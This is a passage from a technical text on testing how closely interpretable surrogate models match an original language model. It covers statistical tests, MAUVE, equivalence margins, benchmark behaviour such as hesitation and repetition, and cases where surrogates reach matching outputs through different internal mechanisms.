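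Researchers can calculate the KL divergence without truncation, but the result then describes a different distribution from the one that produces the text. Jensen–Shannon divergence stays finite even with truncation, because it compares each model's distribution with the average of the two, (P + Q)/2.

Total variation also stays finite, and the same samples give a direct estimate of it:

TV = E_{x ~ P} [ max( 0, 1 − Q(x)/P(x) ) ]

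Each text contributes a number between 0 and 1, so with 1,000 texts the standard error is at most 0.016. This estimate is more informative than a bound converted from a KL divergence. For the two-word surrogate at 100 tokens, it would be near the true value of 0.52, while Pinsker's inequality gives only an upper limit of 0.71. But total variation approaches 1 in long texts, even if the models differ only in their choice of synonyms. Comparing selected features of the texts avoids this problem.

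### Kernel tests

A two-sample test measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution, an assumption called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. The test rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is below a chosen significance level, often 5%. The power of a test is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when the distributions differ.

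Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, used such a test to check whether companies that sell access to Llama models serve the weights that Meta published. For a surrogate, it would work like this:

1. Sample several texts per prompt from each model, with the same settings.
2. For each pair of texts that answer the same prompt, count the positions at which their tokens match. This count is the kernel, a measure of how similar two texts are.
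3. Calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which is the average similarity among the original's texts, plus the average among the surrogate's texts, minus twice the average between the two groups.
4. Shuffle the labels that record which model wrote each text and calculate the MMD again. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the MMD is at least as large as the real one.

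If the models' output distributions are similar, texts from different models match about as often as texts from the same model, and the MMD is close to zero.

Gao and colleagues tested copies of five models on 25 Wikipedia prompts, generating continuations of 50 tokens. With ten texts per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against copies that were quantized or watermarked (altered so that software can recognise their output). It was much weaker against copies that ran in 16-bit arithmetic. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps, even when the training data was code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. It flagged 11 of 31 commercial services. The replacement parts in interpretable surrogates usually raise the loss more than 8-bit quantization does, so this test would probably detect most of these surrogates too.

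The choice of kernel determines which differences the test can find. A kernel that counts matches position by position compares how often each token appears at each position, but not which tokens appear together. Suppose the original answers "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" half the time, while the surrogate answers "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France" equally often. The surrogate's answers are all wrong, yet the MMD is zero. This kernel can also exaggerate differences, because an extra word at the start of a text shifts all the later tokens and makes two nearly identical texts look unrelated.

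A kernel that counts only complete matches would detect the wrong countries. It can detect any difference given enough samples, but long texts almost never match completely, so a small sample is uninformative. If a kernel instead compares only whether each text passes an automatic check, the test looks for a difference in accuracy. Gao and colleagues found that their position-by-position distance predicted differences in programming accuracy only loosely, with an R² of 0.39.

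Other tests use the reference model's probabilities. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that takes one text per prompt from the tested model and typically 100 from the reference model, then checks whether the tested model's tokens rank where random draws from the reference would. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), this test beat MMD in three of four comparisons with quantized models. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of a Gemma and a Mistral model, although those copies differed from the originals.

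### MAUVE

Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *MAUVE*, compare texts by their general character instead of their exact tokens. They designed the measure to compare a model's writing with human writing, but the original's texts can take the place of the human ones:

1. Sample texts from both models. Pillutla and colleagues used 5,000 per setting.
2. Have a separate language model turn each text into an embedding, a vector that represents its content and style.
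3. Group all the vectors into clusters, 500 by default, and calculate the share of each model's texts in each cluster. Call these shares P̃ and Q̃.
4. Form mixtures R = λP̃ + (1 − λ)Q̃ for many values of λ between 0 and 1. For each mixture, calculate KL(P̃‖R) and KL(Q̃‖R), which are always finite because R includes both models' clusters.
5. Convert each divergence to exp(−5 · KL), plot one against the other, and measure the area under the curve.

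The score is 1 if the cluster shares are identical and approaches 0 as they differ more. When GPT-2 continued web text, its score against human writing was 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with ordinary sampling and 0.94 with nucleus sampling. Across eight combinations of model size and sampling method, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's judgements of how human-like the text was.

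Pimentel and colleagues found that this success came from the clustering, not the area under the curve, since older divergences did at least as well when they used the same clusters. They also show that the KL divergence over texts equals the divergence between the cluster shares plus the divergence within the clusters, and that MAUVE omits the second part. Removing every "a", "an" and "the" from the texts barely changed the cluster-based scores. If a surrogate gets a number wrong, its text could easily still fall in the right cluster.

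The embedding model can hide much larger faults. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replaced ten consecutive tokens with random ones in human-written passages of about 256 tokens, then used MAUVE to compare the altered passages with other human-written ones.

| Position of the random tokens | Score with GPT-2 embeddings | Score with RoBERTa embeddings |
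|---|---|---|
| None | 0.961 | 0.969 |
| Start | 0.949 | 0.037 |
| Middle | 0.898 | 0.100 |
| End | 0.005 | 0.036 |

MAUVE takes the embedding from the last token of each text, using GPT-2 by default. GPT-2 mostly attends to nearby tokens, so nonsense near the start has little effect, and a surrogate that began with gibberish and then wrote normally could score almost perfectly.

Embedding-based estimates can also miss differences that appear late in long texts. *ACTG-ARL* (2025) lists five embedding models from earlier evaluations that read at most the first 75 to 256 tokens by default. It also found that weaker embedding models gave the same data higher scores. Simpler features can be unreliable too, since *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) reports poor results from comparing short word sequences.

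Scores are comparable only if they are computed with the same embedding model, number of clusters and scaling constant (5 in the formula above). With 5,000 texts from each model and 500 clusters, each cluster contains about ten texts per model, and chance changes that count by about three. Two samples from the original model will therefore score below 1, and their score is the baseline for judging the surrogate.

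### Training a classifier to tell the models apart

A classifier can learn which features separate the models, so the researcher doesn't have to choose them. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the method:

1. Collect equal numbers of texts from both models and label each with its source.
2. Shuffle the texts and split them into a training set and a test set.
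3. Train a classifier on the training set to predict the source.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

If the models have the same output distribution, the classifier's accuracy on n test texts has a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). With 1,000 test texts this is 1.6 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 52.6% is significant at the 5% level. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's power formula implies that a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% needs about 620 test texts for 80% power.

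One experiment used a small neural network to separate conference papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning. With 216 test papers, the classifier test detected the difference in every run, and the best MMD test detected it in 91% of runs. The two subjects have different vocabularies, so separating them is much easier than separating a surrogate from its original.

The classifier's accuracy also gives a lower bound on total variation (TV). The best possible classifier has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, so a true accuracy of 55% implies a TV of at least 0.10. For a surrogate, the best classifier needs no training, because it picks whichever model gives the text the higher probability. A trained classifier is therefore mainly useful for finding out how the two models' texts differ. Researchers can read the texts it classifies most confidently, or give it only part of each text, such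 as the final answer.

Low accuracy may mean only that the classifier was too simple or had too little training data. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that texts used for training can't also be used for testing, and that counting right and wrong guesses makes the test less powerful. Using the classifier's probabilities instead of its guesses would keep more information. High accuracy can mislead too, since the difference the classifier detects may be harmless.

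### How many texts a test needs

The calculation is simplest for a behaviour that each text either shows or doesn't, such as a refusal. Suppose the original shows it at a rate p₁ and the surrogate at a rate p₂. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of independent texts needed from each model is about

n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², from the normal distribution.

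| Rates to tell apart | Texts per model |
|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 52.5% | 6,270 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,310 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many texts. Texts from a few prompts provide less information than the same number from different prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. Using the same random numbers to sample from the models can reduce the number of texts needed.

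### Showing that two models are close enough

With 300 texts per model, a test has only 23% power to detect a difference between rates of 50% and 55%, so it would miss that difference about three times in four. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that the surrogate matches the original model, and a test with fewer texts would be even more likely to produce one.

A very large test has the opposite problem, because with enough texts a sensitive test will reject even an excellent surrogate. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tests the null hypothesis that a model's parameters haven't changed, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looks for changes in the probabilities of a single output token. Checking for any change makes sense for a commercial service, but researchers have altered the surrogate themselves, so they already know it has changed.

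Liu and Gandy (2026) reverse the hypotheses in *Kernel Tests of Equivalence*. Their null hypothesis is that the distance between the distributions is at least θ, a margin chosen in advance. Rejecting it is evidence that the models are closer than θ, and the significance level limits the risk of wrongly declaring them equivalent.

A confidence interval is enough to test whether two models' behaviour rates are equivalent. If the whole 90% interval for the difference between the rates lies between −θ and +θ, the rates are equivalent within θ at the 5% level. With θ at 5 percentage points, 300 texts per model and observed rates of 50% for both, the interval is ±6.7 points, so the test can't show equivalence even though the observed rates match. If the true rates are both 50%, about 1,710 texts per model give an 80% chance of showing equivalence. If they are 50% and 52%, the same chance requires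 about 3,430 texts per model.

The margin should depend on the claim the surrogate has to support. Suppose editing one of the surrogate's parts lowers its refusal rate from 50% to 30%, and a researcher wants to claim that the same edit would make the original refuse less. If the two models' rates are within 5 points of each other both before and after the edit, the original's rate falls by between 10 and 30 points, and the claim holds. With a margin of 15 points, the original's rate could fall by as much as 50 points or rise by as much as 10.

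In practice, the margin should be at least as large as the noise floor. If the original's own rate shifts by 1 point when it runs in another number format, then with a margin of half a point the surrogate would have to meet a stricter standard than the original does. The researcher should also fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they could always choose one wide enough for the surrogate to pass.

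Liu and Gandy propose calculating the margin from the data, as the smallest value at which the test would reach a chosen power. The same reasoning for the behaviour rate gives a margin of about 12 points with 300 texts and 80% power. A margin chosen this way reflects what the test can detect, not how much difference is acceptable. If 12 points is too much for the claim, more texts are needed.

They also built equivalence tests based on MMD and tried them on simulated data and images of handwritten digits. A version that assumed a normal distribution declared equivalence too often when the margin was small. Another, which resampled the data, controlled the error rate but was less likely to declare equivalence when the distributions really were close. On text, either version would miss any difference that its kernel misses. If the kernel matched text position by position, the surrogate that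 answers "Paris, Italy" would count as equivalent at any margin, given enough samples.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) scores each text for a behaviour and tests the null hypothesis that the distance between the two models' scores is at most ε. Researchers can check the result after every new text without raising the rate of false alarms, which suits continuous monitoring. Although the test has a tolerance, it isn't an equivalence test. Closeness is its null hypothesis, so the absence of an alarm doesn't establish that the scores are close.

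For short texts, the direct estimate of total variation can establish equivalence for every behaviour at once. Each text contributes a value between 0 and 1, so by Hoeffding's inequality, adding 0.04 to an estimate from 1,000 independent texts gives an upper limit with 95% confidence. If the estimate is 0.01, no behaviour rate differs by more than about 5 percentage points on that kind of prompt, including behaviours nobody thought to measure. For long texts, the estimate is usually too close to 1 to help, so researchers have to choose specific behaviours and set a margin for each.

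## Comparing behaviour on long tasks

When answers are thousands of tokens long, a surrogate will rarely reproduce the original model's wording. It may still solve the same problems, write at similar length and correct itself about as often, and researchers can measure these behaviours directly. To interpret the results, they need the original's scores, a simple baseline without the interpretable parts, and an upper reference that shows how well a similar replacement could do if it did not have to be interpretable.

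### A surrogate for the effects of reasoning training

Hu and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering. DeepSeek made it by training a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on 800,000 samples from a larger reasoning model. The researchers wanted to know what this training had changed in the MLPs.

Their transcoder adapters leave the base model's MLPs in place and learn only this change:

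base MLP(x) + adapter(x) ≈ original MLP(x)

Each of the 28 layers has an adapter with 8,192 features, and training adjusts only the adapters. On average, 0.1 to 10 features per layer are active for each token, compared with 20 to 200 in typical transcoders, because the change is simpler than the full computation.

Training minimises these quantities:

- The output loss is the KL divergence between the original's and the surrogate's next-token distributions.
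- The hidden-state loss is the squared difference between the two models' residual streams after each layer, relative to the squared size of the original's.
- Two bridging losses test mixtures of the models. One runs the surrogate up to some layer and the original from there on, and the other does the reverse. Each measures the KL divergence between the original's prediction and the mixture's.
- The sparsity penalty adds up the feature activations, weighting each by the size of the vector that the feature writes.

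Hu and colleagues gave the four reconstruction losses equal weight and varied the sparsity penalty to produce five surrogates.

The bridging losses discourage adapters from relying on later adapters to correct their mistakes. With 28 layers, there are about 268 million ways to mix original and surrogate layers. The bridging losses cover only the mixtures that switch models once, but they made a difference. A surrogate trained without these losses still reconstructed the residual stream well, but its KL divergence rose when the researchers replaced only some of the layers.

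The adapters trained on 50,000 reasoning transcripts from another model, QwQ-32B. They never trained on their own rollouts or on the original model's text, so the surrogates' long answers tested how well they generalised.

### Choosing behaviours and reference points

A behaviour is useful for the comparison if the original shows it and the baseline doesn't. If both score 90% on a test, a surrogate's 90% could come entirely from the parts it shares with the baseline. The behaviour must also be relevant to the claim. Someone who wants to explain refusals needs to measure refusals, even if the surrogate does well at mathematics.

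Hu and colleagues were studying reasoning, so they chose four mathematics and science benchmarks on which reasoning training had raised accuracy. They also measured answer length and how often the models wrote "wait". These measures need no answer key, and they can show that a model works through a problem differently even when its final answer is the same.

The table lists their reference points. Disagreement is the share of positions in the original's text where a model's most likely token differs from the original's. The last column is an average over the four benchmarks.

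| Model | Attention layers | MLPs | Disagreement | Answers cut short for repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Base | Base | 39.2% | Not reported |
| Hybrid | Original | Base | 28.5% | 31.6% |
| Sparsest surrogate | Original | Base plus adapters | 13.6% | 12.0% |
| Densest surrogate | Original | Base plus adapters | 9.2% | 3.3% |
| Fine-tuned reference | Original | Base, fine-tuned | 8.5% | 1.2% |
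| Original | Original | Original | 0% | 0.2% |

The hybrid is the most important baseline. The surrogates share the original's attention layers, which reasoning training had also changed, so those layers alone might have produced the surrogates' reasoning. The hybrid has the same attention layers but no adapters, and it hardly reasons. It averaged about 1,200 tokens per answer and 29.4% accuracy.

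Combining parts of two models might cause faults that are easy to repair, so a fair test of the hybrid baseline should include attempts to repair them. Hu and colleagues retrained the hybrid's normalisation parameters, which raised average accuracy only to 29.9%. Putting worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy to about 15%.

For the upper reference, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the hybrid's MLPs to match the original's predictions, without requiring sparsity. This reference fell short of the original on the benchmarks by about as much as the surrogates did. They conclude that the remaining gap probably comes from the training data, which differed from the data used to train the original. Without the reference, a reader might have attributed the gap to the adapters' sparsity. The reference isn't a strict upper limit, because better data or longer training could improve it.

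A recovery rate can summarise such comparisons too. Here it is the surrogate's gain over a baseline divided by the original's gain over the same baseline, so it depends on which baseline is used. If the original scores 90%, the surrogate 80%, the hybrid 60% and the base model 50%, recovery is 75% relative to the base model but 67% relative to the hybrid. The lower figure better describes what the adapters contribute, because it excludes the gain from the attention layers.

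*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* also measures how much of a fine-tuned model's performance a hybrid recovers, but it builds the hybrid differently. It adds steering vectors, directions that trigger particular behaviours, to a base model's activations and uses a classifier to determine when to apply each one.

### How token agreement compared with behaviour

The surrogates wrote answers about as long as the original's and typically recovered 50–90% of the accuracy gain. The hybrid showed little of this behaviour, even though it agreed with the original on 71.5% of tokens. Much of any text is easy to predict, so two models can agree on most tokens and still approach a problem differently.

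The surrogates kept the original model's behaviour even though they often disagreed with it on individual tokens. At the measured rates, the densest surrogate would disagree with the original on about 1,200 tokens of one of the original's 13,000-token answers, and the sparsest on about 1,800. Most of these disagreements must have been harmless or recoverable.

Disagreement ranked the models correctly. Moving from the base model to the fine-tuned reference reduces it by 30.7 percentage points. The hybrid achieves 35% of that reduction and the sparsest surrogate 83%, leaving their disagreement at 28.5% and 13.6% respectively. Long reasoning appears somewhere between these two rates, but this could be seen only in the generated answers.

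The match in length may partly reflect how the researchers handled answers that got stuck repeating themselves. Their software cut an answer short when one repeated phrase filled more than a quarter of a 200-token window, and they counted only the tokens before the cut. On AIME 2025, this happened to 27% of the sparsest surrogate's answers, 6% of the densest surrogate's and none of the original's. If the sparsest surrogate's cut answers had continued to the limit of 32,768 tokens, they alone would have contributed about 8,700 tokens to its average length.

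Cutting the answers is reasonable for measuring how long the models reason, but the surrogate also differs from the original in how often it repeats itself, so the repetition rate belongs in the results. Accuracy varied much less between the surrogates than the repetition rate did. Hu and colleagues suggest that the loops mostly occurred on problems too hard for either surrogate to solve. A researcher who measured only accuracy could therefore have missed the repetition.

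### Removing the features behind "wait"

Researchers usually build surrogates to make predictions about the original, and they can test a prediction by editing both models. Hu and colleagues did this with hesitation, the habit of writing "wait" and reconsidering. In one example, the surrogate found the correct answer to an AIME problem and then wrote "Wait". They traced the influences on that word and found mainly features that promote hesitation words and features active only on formatting tokens in the prompt. They found no features for checking the answer or expressing doubt about it.

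They then used fixed rules to find all such features. There were 4,812 that promoted hesitation words and 811 that responded to formatting, together 2.4% of the total. They removed these features from a surrogate and, separately, added them to the hybrid.

| Model | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| Full surrogate | 5.5 |
| Without hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Without hesitation or formatting features | 0.5 |
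| Hybrid | Near 0 |
| Hybrid with formatting features | 0.2 |
| Hybrid with hesitation features | 1.5 |
| Hybrid with both groups | 8.2 |

Removing both groups shortened the average answer from 7,800 to 3,500 tokens. Adding both to the hybrid increased hesitation far more than adding either alone, which supports the idea that they work together. Adding or removing these 5,623 features had more effect than doing the same with 50,000 randomly chosen ones.

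When the researchers removed both groups, accuracy did not change on three of the four benchmarks, but it fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025. Each model answered each of that benchmark's 30 problems ten times, so the drop is 18 answers out of 300 and could partly be chance.

To test the same edit in the original, the researchers added an adapter that subtracted the output the selected features would have produced. At full strength, this made the original's output incoherent. At half strength, its answers became shorter and its accuracy fell slightly. The surrogate had predicted the direction of the effect, but not how strong the edit could be before the original's output became incoherent. The researchers suspect that the adapters' features receive somewhat different inputs in the original than in the surrogate. Subtracting random features from the original at half strength would show how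 much of the shortening was specific to hesitation.

These results also show that a rare behaviour can have little effect on token agreement. Suppose a surrogate matches the original except that it never writes "wait". If the original would have written the word 5.5 times per 1,000 tokens, the two models would disagree at only about 0.6% of positions, far less than the fine-tuned reference's 8.5%. Yet the surrogate's answers might be much shorter. The few tokens that change the course of an answer therefore need to be tested separately.

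### When a spliced autoencoder stops a model answering

Fidelity can also fail abruptly when the task changes. In *Line of Sight*, Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual stream of LLaVA-NeXT, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images as well as text as input. The training data were mostly image captions and simple instructions. On held-out captions, the SAEs' loss-recovered scores were fairly competitive with published results for language models.

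The researchers then tested the model on three benchmarks of questions about images. When they spliced in an SAE only at the image tokens, accuracy fell slightly. When they spliced it in at every token, accuracy dropped to near chance and the model failed to give coherent responses.

The image-only result is encouraging evidence that the SAE represents images well, but it doesn't test generation, because the model still processed the question and generated its answer with its ordinary activations. When the SAE was applied at every token, it also affected the words the model was generating.

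Rajaram and colleagues think the collapse probably happened because multiple-choice questions were unlike the captions used for training. A researcher could check this by measuring the KL divergence between the two models on the benchmark questions and the original's answers to them. If the divergence were high, a per-token test on suitable text would have revealed the problem. If it were low, the collapse would more likely be due to what happens after the surrogate's first mistakes.

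The adapters of Hu and colleagues had several advantages over these SAEs. They were trained on reasoning transcripts similar to the test tasks, they were trained directly to match the original model's predictions, and they had to reproduce only a change in the MLPs. The SAEs had to reproduce the entire residual stream, with about five active features per token. It is unclear from this comparison which difference matters most, but high loss recovered on captions was poor evidence about answering questions.

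### How equal scores can hide different answers

A surrogate may be as accurate as the original but get different questions right. If each model answers 60% of questions correctly, they could be right on the same 60%, or they could both be right on as few as 20%. In the second case, the original alone would be right on 40% of the questions and the surrogate alone on the other 40%, so the models would differ in correctness on 80%.

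Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Equivalency*, prove the general limits. If the accuracies are a and b, the share of questions that both models answer correctly lies between

max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b)

If two models each have 95% accuracy, both answer at least 90% of the questions correctly, so they can differ in correctness on at most 10%. Equal accuracy is least informative when each model gets about half the questions right, because they could then differ on nearly all of them.

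Quantized copies of a model can have similar accuracy but give different answers. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) reports that a model with 0.6 billion parameters scored 49.6% on four-way multiple-choice questions, and a copy stored in about 6 bits per weight scored 49.8%. However, 15.8% of the 6-bit copy's answers differed from those of an 8-bit copy. The 8-bit copy's answers differed from the original's on 5.0% of questions, which the paper treats as the noise floor.

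Dutta and colleagues explain why gains and losses often nearly cancel. Models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so small errors change wrong answers more often than right ones, and some of the changed wrong answers become right. On one benchmark, a 4-bit version of Llama 2 70B changed 13.2% of the original's wrong answers and 5.0% of its right ones.

Suppose the original model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. If a surrogate changes 5% of the right answers, it loses 30. If it also changes 15% of the wrong answers, and half of those changes are to the right option, it gains 30. Its accuracy is still 60%, although 90 of its answers differ from the original's.

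The flip rate that Dutta and colleagues use counts only 60 of those 90 changes, because it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. That suits someone who cares only about correctness. But a researcher studying the original model should count all 90, because a surrogate that makes different mistakes may be a poor guide to why the original makes its own.

Quantization may change longer answers more often. Dutta and colleagues tested quantized models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require several steps of written reasoning. Between 12% and 30% of the answers switched between right and wrong, compared with 2–4% on a test of short factual answers. The mathematics problems were also harder, so length alone may not explain the difference.

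Comparing individual answers requires running both models with the same setup. Rababah and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B scored 81.1% on a science benchmark before quantization, 64.2% at 8 bits and 64.6% at 3 bits. Quantization alone is unlikely to explain a 17-point drop at 8 bits with no further drop at 3 bits. The original may have run with different software or prompts, so these results don't show how many answers quantization changed. Testing a copy that should be almost identical to the original helps detect such problems.

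Average length can hide differences in the same way. If the original writes 4,000 tokens on every problem and a surrogate writes 1,000 on half and 7,000 on the rest, their averages match. Hu and colleagues' surrogates wrote longer answers on the benchmarks where the original did, which is better evidence than a single average. A stricter test would compare the models' typical lengths on each problem, using several samples from each model.

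### Whether KL divergence predicts benchmark scores

Running long tasks takes a lot of compute, so many people use KL divergence to choose between quantized models. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B. It compares each version's KL divergence on Wikipedia text with its average score on benchmarks of coding, mathematics, instruction following and tool use.

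To explain the results, they separate two aspects of disagreement. Volume is the number of questions on which exactly one of the models is right. Direction is the share of those questions that the quantized model gets right. For N questions,

quantized score = original score + volume · (2 · direction − 1) / N

Now imagine two surrogates of an original that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly.

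| | Slightly worse surrogate | Equal-scoring surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Right only for the surrogate | 0 | 100 |
| Right only for the original | 20 | 100 |
| Volume | 20 | 200 |
| Direction | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score | 68% | 70% |

The model that scores 68% is much better for studying the original, because it has the same outcome as the original on 980 questions, compared with 800 for the model that scores 70%. Someone choosing a model to use might prefer the one that scores 70%.

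The next table gives the rank correlations of KL divergence with score, volume and direction. The near-original models are those with a divergence of at most 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 nats for Devstral.

| Models | Score | Volume | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 Qwen versions | −0.72 | +0.97 | −0.70 |
| 17 near-original Qwen versions | 0.00 | +0.94 | −0.14 |
| All 41 Devstral versions | −0.86 | +0.92 | −0.86 |
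| 16 near-original Devstral versions | −0.24 | +0.55 | −0.41 |

Models with higher divergence scored worse over the whole range, but the researchers found no reliable relationship among near-original models. They tried 14 variants of the measurement, including the median, the 90th and 99th percentiles, perplexity, agreement on the top token, longer contexts and KL divergence on answers only. For near-original models, no variant had a correlation with average score stronger than 0.25 in either direction, so the high percentiles didn't help to pick the best-scoring model.

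This evidence is weaker than a correlation of zero suggests. Nikolić and colleagues chose the cutoffs so that the correlation below them would not be significant, which makes the result partly circular. They repeated the analysis on models that kept at least 99% of the original's score and found correlations of −0.07 and −0.23, but selecting models with similar scores makes any relationship harder to detect. For the 17 Qwen versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.53 to +0.54, so a fairly strong relationship remains possible.

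One exception was a benchmark of visual mathematics problems, where KL divergence had a correlation of −0.51 with the scores of the near-original Qwen versions. On this benchmark the versions reasoned before answering, which no other test allowed. KL divergence may therefore be a better guide to quality when answers are long, but a single benchmark can't establish that.

The authors also have a commercial interest in the subject. All four are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes quantized models, including 18 of the 69 in the study. In the near-original Qwen group, ByteShape's two models have the highest divergences, and one of them has the highest score. A finding that KL divergence can't identify the best of these models therefore favours the company's products.

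Without those two models, the correlation recalculated from the published figures is about −0.28 instead of 0.00. With 15 models, this is still not significant. It is also close to the −0.24 for Devstral, whose near-original group contains no ByteShape models. There is therefore no clear relationship, whether or not the company's models are included.

The correlation with volume, the number of questions on which a model differs from the original, matters more to a researcher interested in fidelity. KL divergence measures how far a model has moved from the original, whether or not the change improves its answers. Among near-original models, those with higher divergence still differed from the original on more questions. A surrogate that corrects the original's mistakes would score well on a benchmark, but the corrections would rightly raise its KL divergence.

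This relationship varied by task. Among near-original Devstral versions, the correlation with volume was only 0.20 on instruction following. Code can tolerate many changes in wording because different programs can do the same job. KL divergence is therefore useful for choosing surrogates to test, but it can't replace counting the changed answers.

Per-token fidelity may also be less reliable for comparing different kinds of surrogate. Felicio compared two methods of pruning (removing weights) on Gemma 3 4B. On GSM8K, both pruned models had a KL divergence of 0.10 nats and changed the top token at nearly the same rate, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8. The first must have changed the outcome on at least a third of the questions, while the second could have changed as few as 5%. An SAE and a transcoder with the same divergence might likewise differ in how many answers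 they change.

### Why the same behaviour can have different causes

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives a small example of a surrogate that matches the original's outputs through a different mechanism. The original is a layer that returns the absolute value of each input independently. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned to do the same. When one input pattern, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, was made to appear in 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that responded to the whole pattern and produced the whole output.

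This shortcut lowers the sparsity penalty because one active feature replaces three. Suppose the feature adds up the first three inputs, subtracts 2 and writes the result in all three places. In the repeated pattern, where all three inputs are 1, it correctly writes 1, 1 and 1. If the first input drops to 0.5, the original returns 0.5, 1 and 1, but this feature alone writes 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A test on the repeated pattern would show perfect agreement, but a researcher who read the transcoder would wrongly conclude that the three inputs affect one another.

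Cross-layer transcoders can make a different mistake by skipping intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes a logical function in several steps. The transcoder matched the model's behaviour but replaced the chain of steps with a sum of direct connections from input to output. In a language model, such a surrogate could make an answer that depends on intermediate calculations look memorised.

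A replacement part can reconstruct a component's output with little error even when its features differ substantially from the model's true ones. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests replacement parts on a model whose true internal features are known. A transcoder reconstructed the MLP's output with a normalised squared error of 0.01, but its features' output directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.709 with the true ones. An SAE did worse on both measures, with an error of 0.038 and a similarity of 0.465.

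One remedy is to compare the Jacobians of the original layer and its replacement. A Jacobian lists how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the example with the repeated pattern, the original's first output responds only to its first input, while the transcoder's responds to all three. When Olah penalised this difference during training, the memorised feature disappeared. Olah describes the work as preliminary and doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in real models, where single neurons can take part in several unrelated features.

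*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports that pruned neurons outperformed transcoders in late layers by 0.1 to 0.2 in cosine similarity. This held for all six transcoders tested, in Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. A surrogate whose features are easier to name can therefore be less faithful to how the layer responds to small changes.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that a graph traced through a surrogate is only a hypothesis until someone intervenes in the original. Hu and colleagues' hesitation test meets this standard because they measured the effect of the edit on the original's answers. The test supports their claim that these features affect answer length, but not a claim that the original contains the same 5,623 features.

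A researcher can run such a test by using the surrogate to predict how an edit will change a behaviour, making the edit in the original, and comparing the size and direction of the predicted and actual changes. Some prompts should differ from the replacement parts' training data. In Olah's example, the memorised feature and the original match on the repeated pattern, so only inputs that differ from it would reveal the shortcut.
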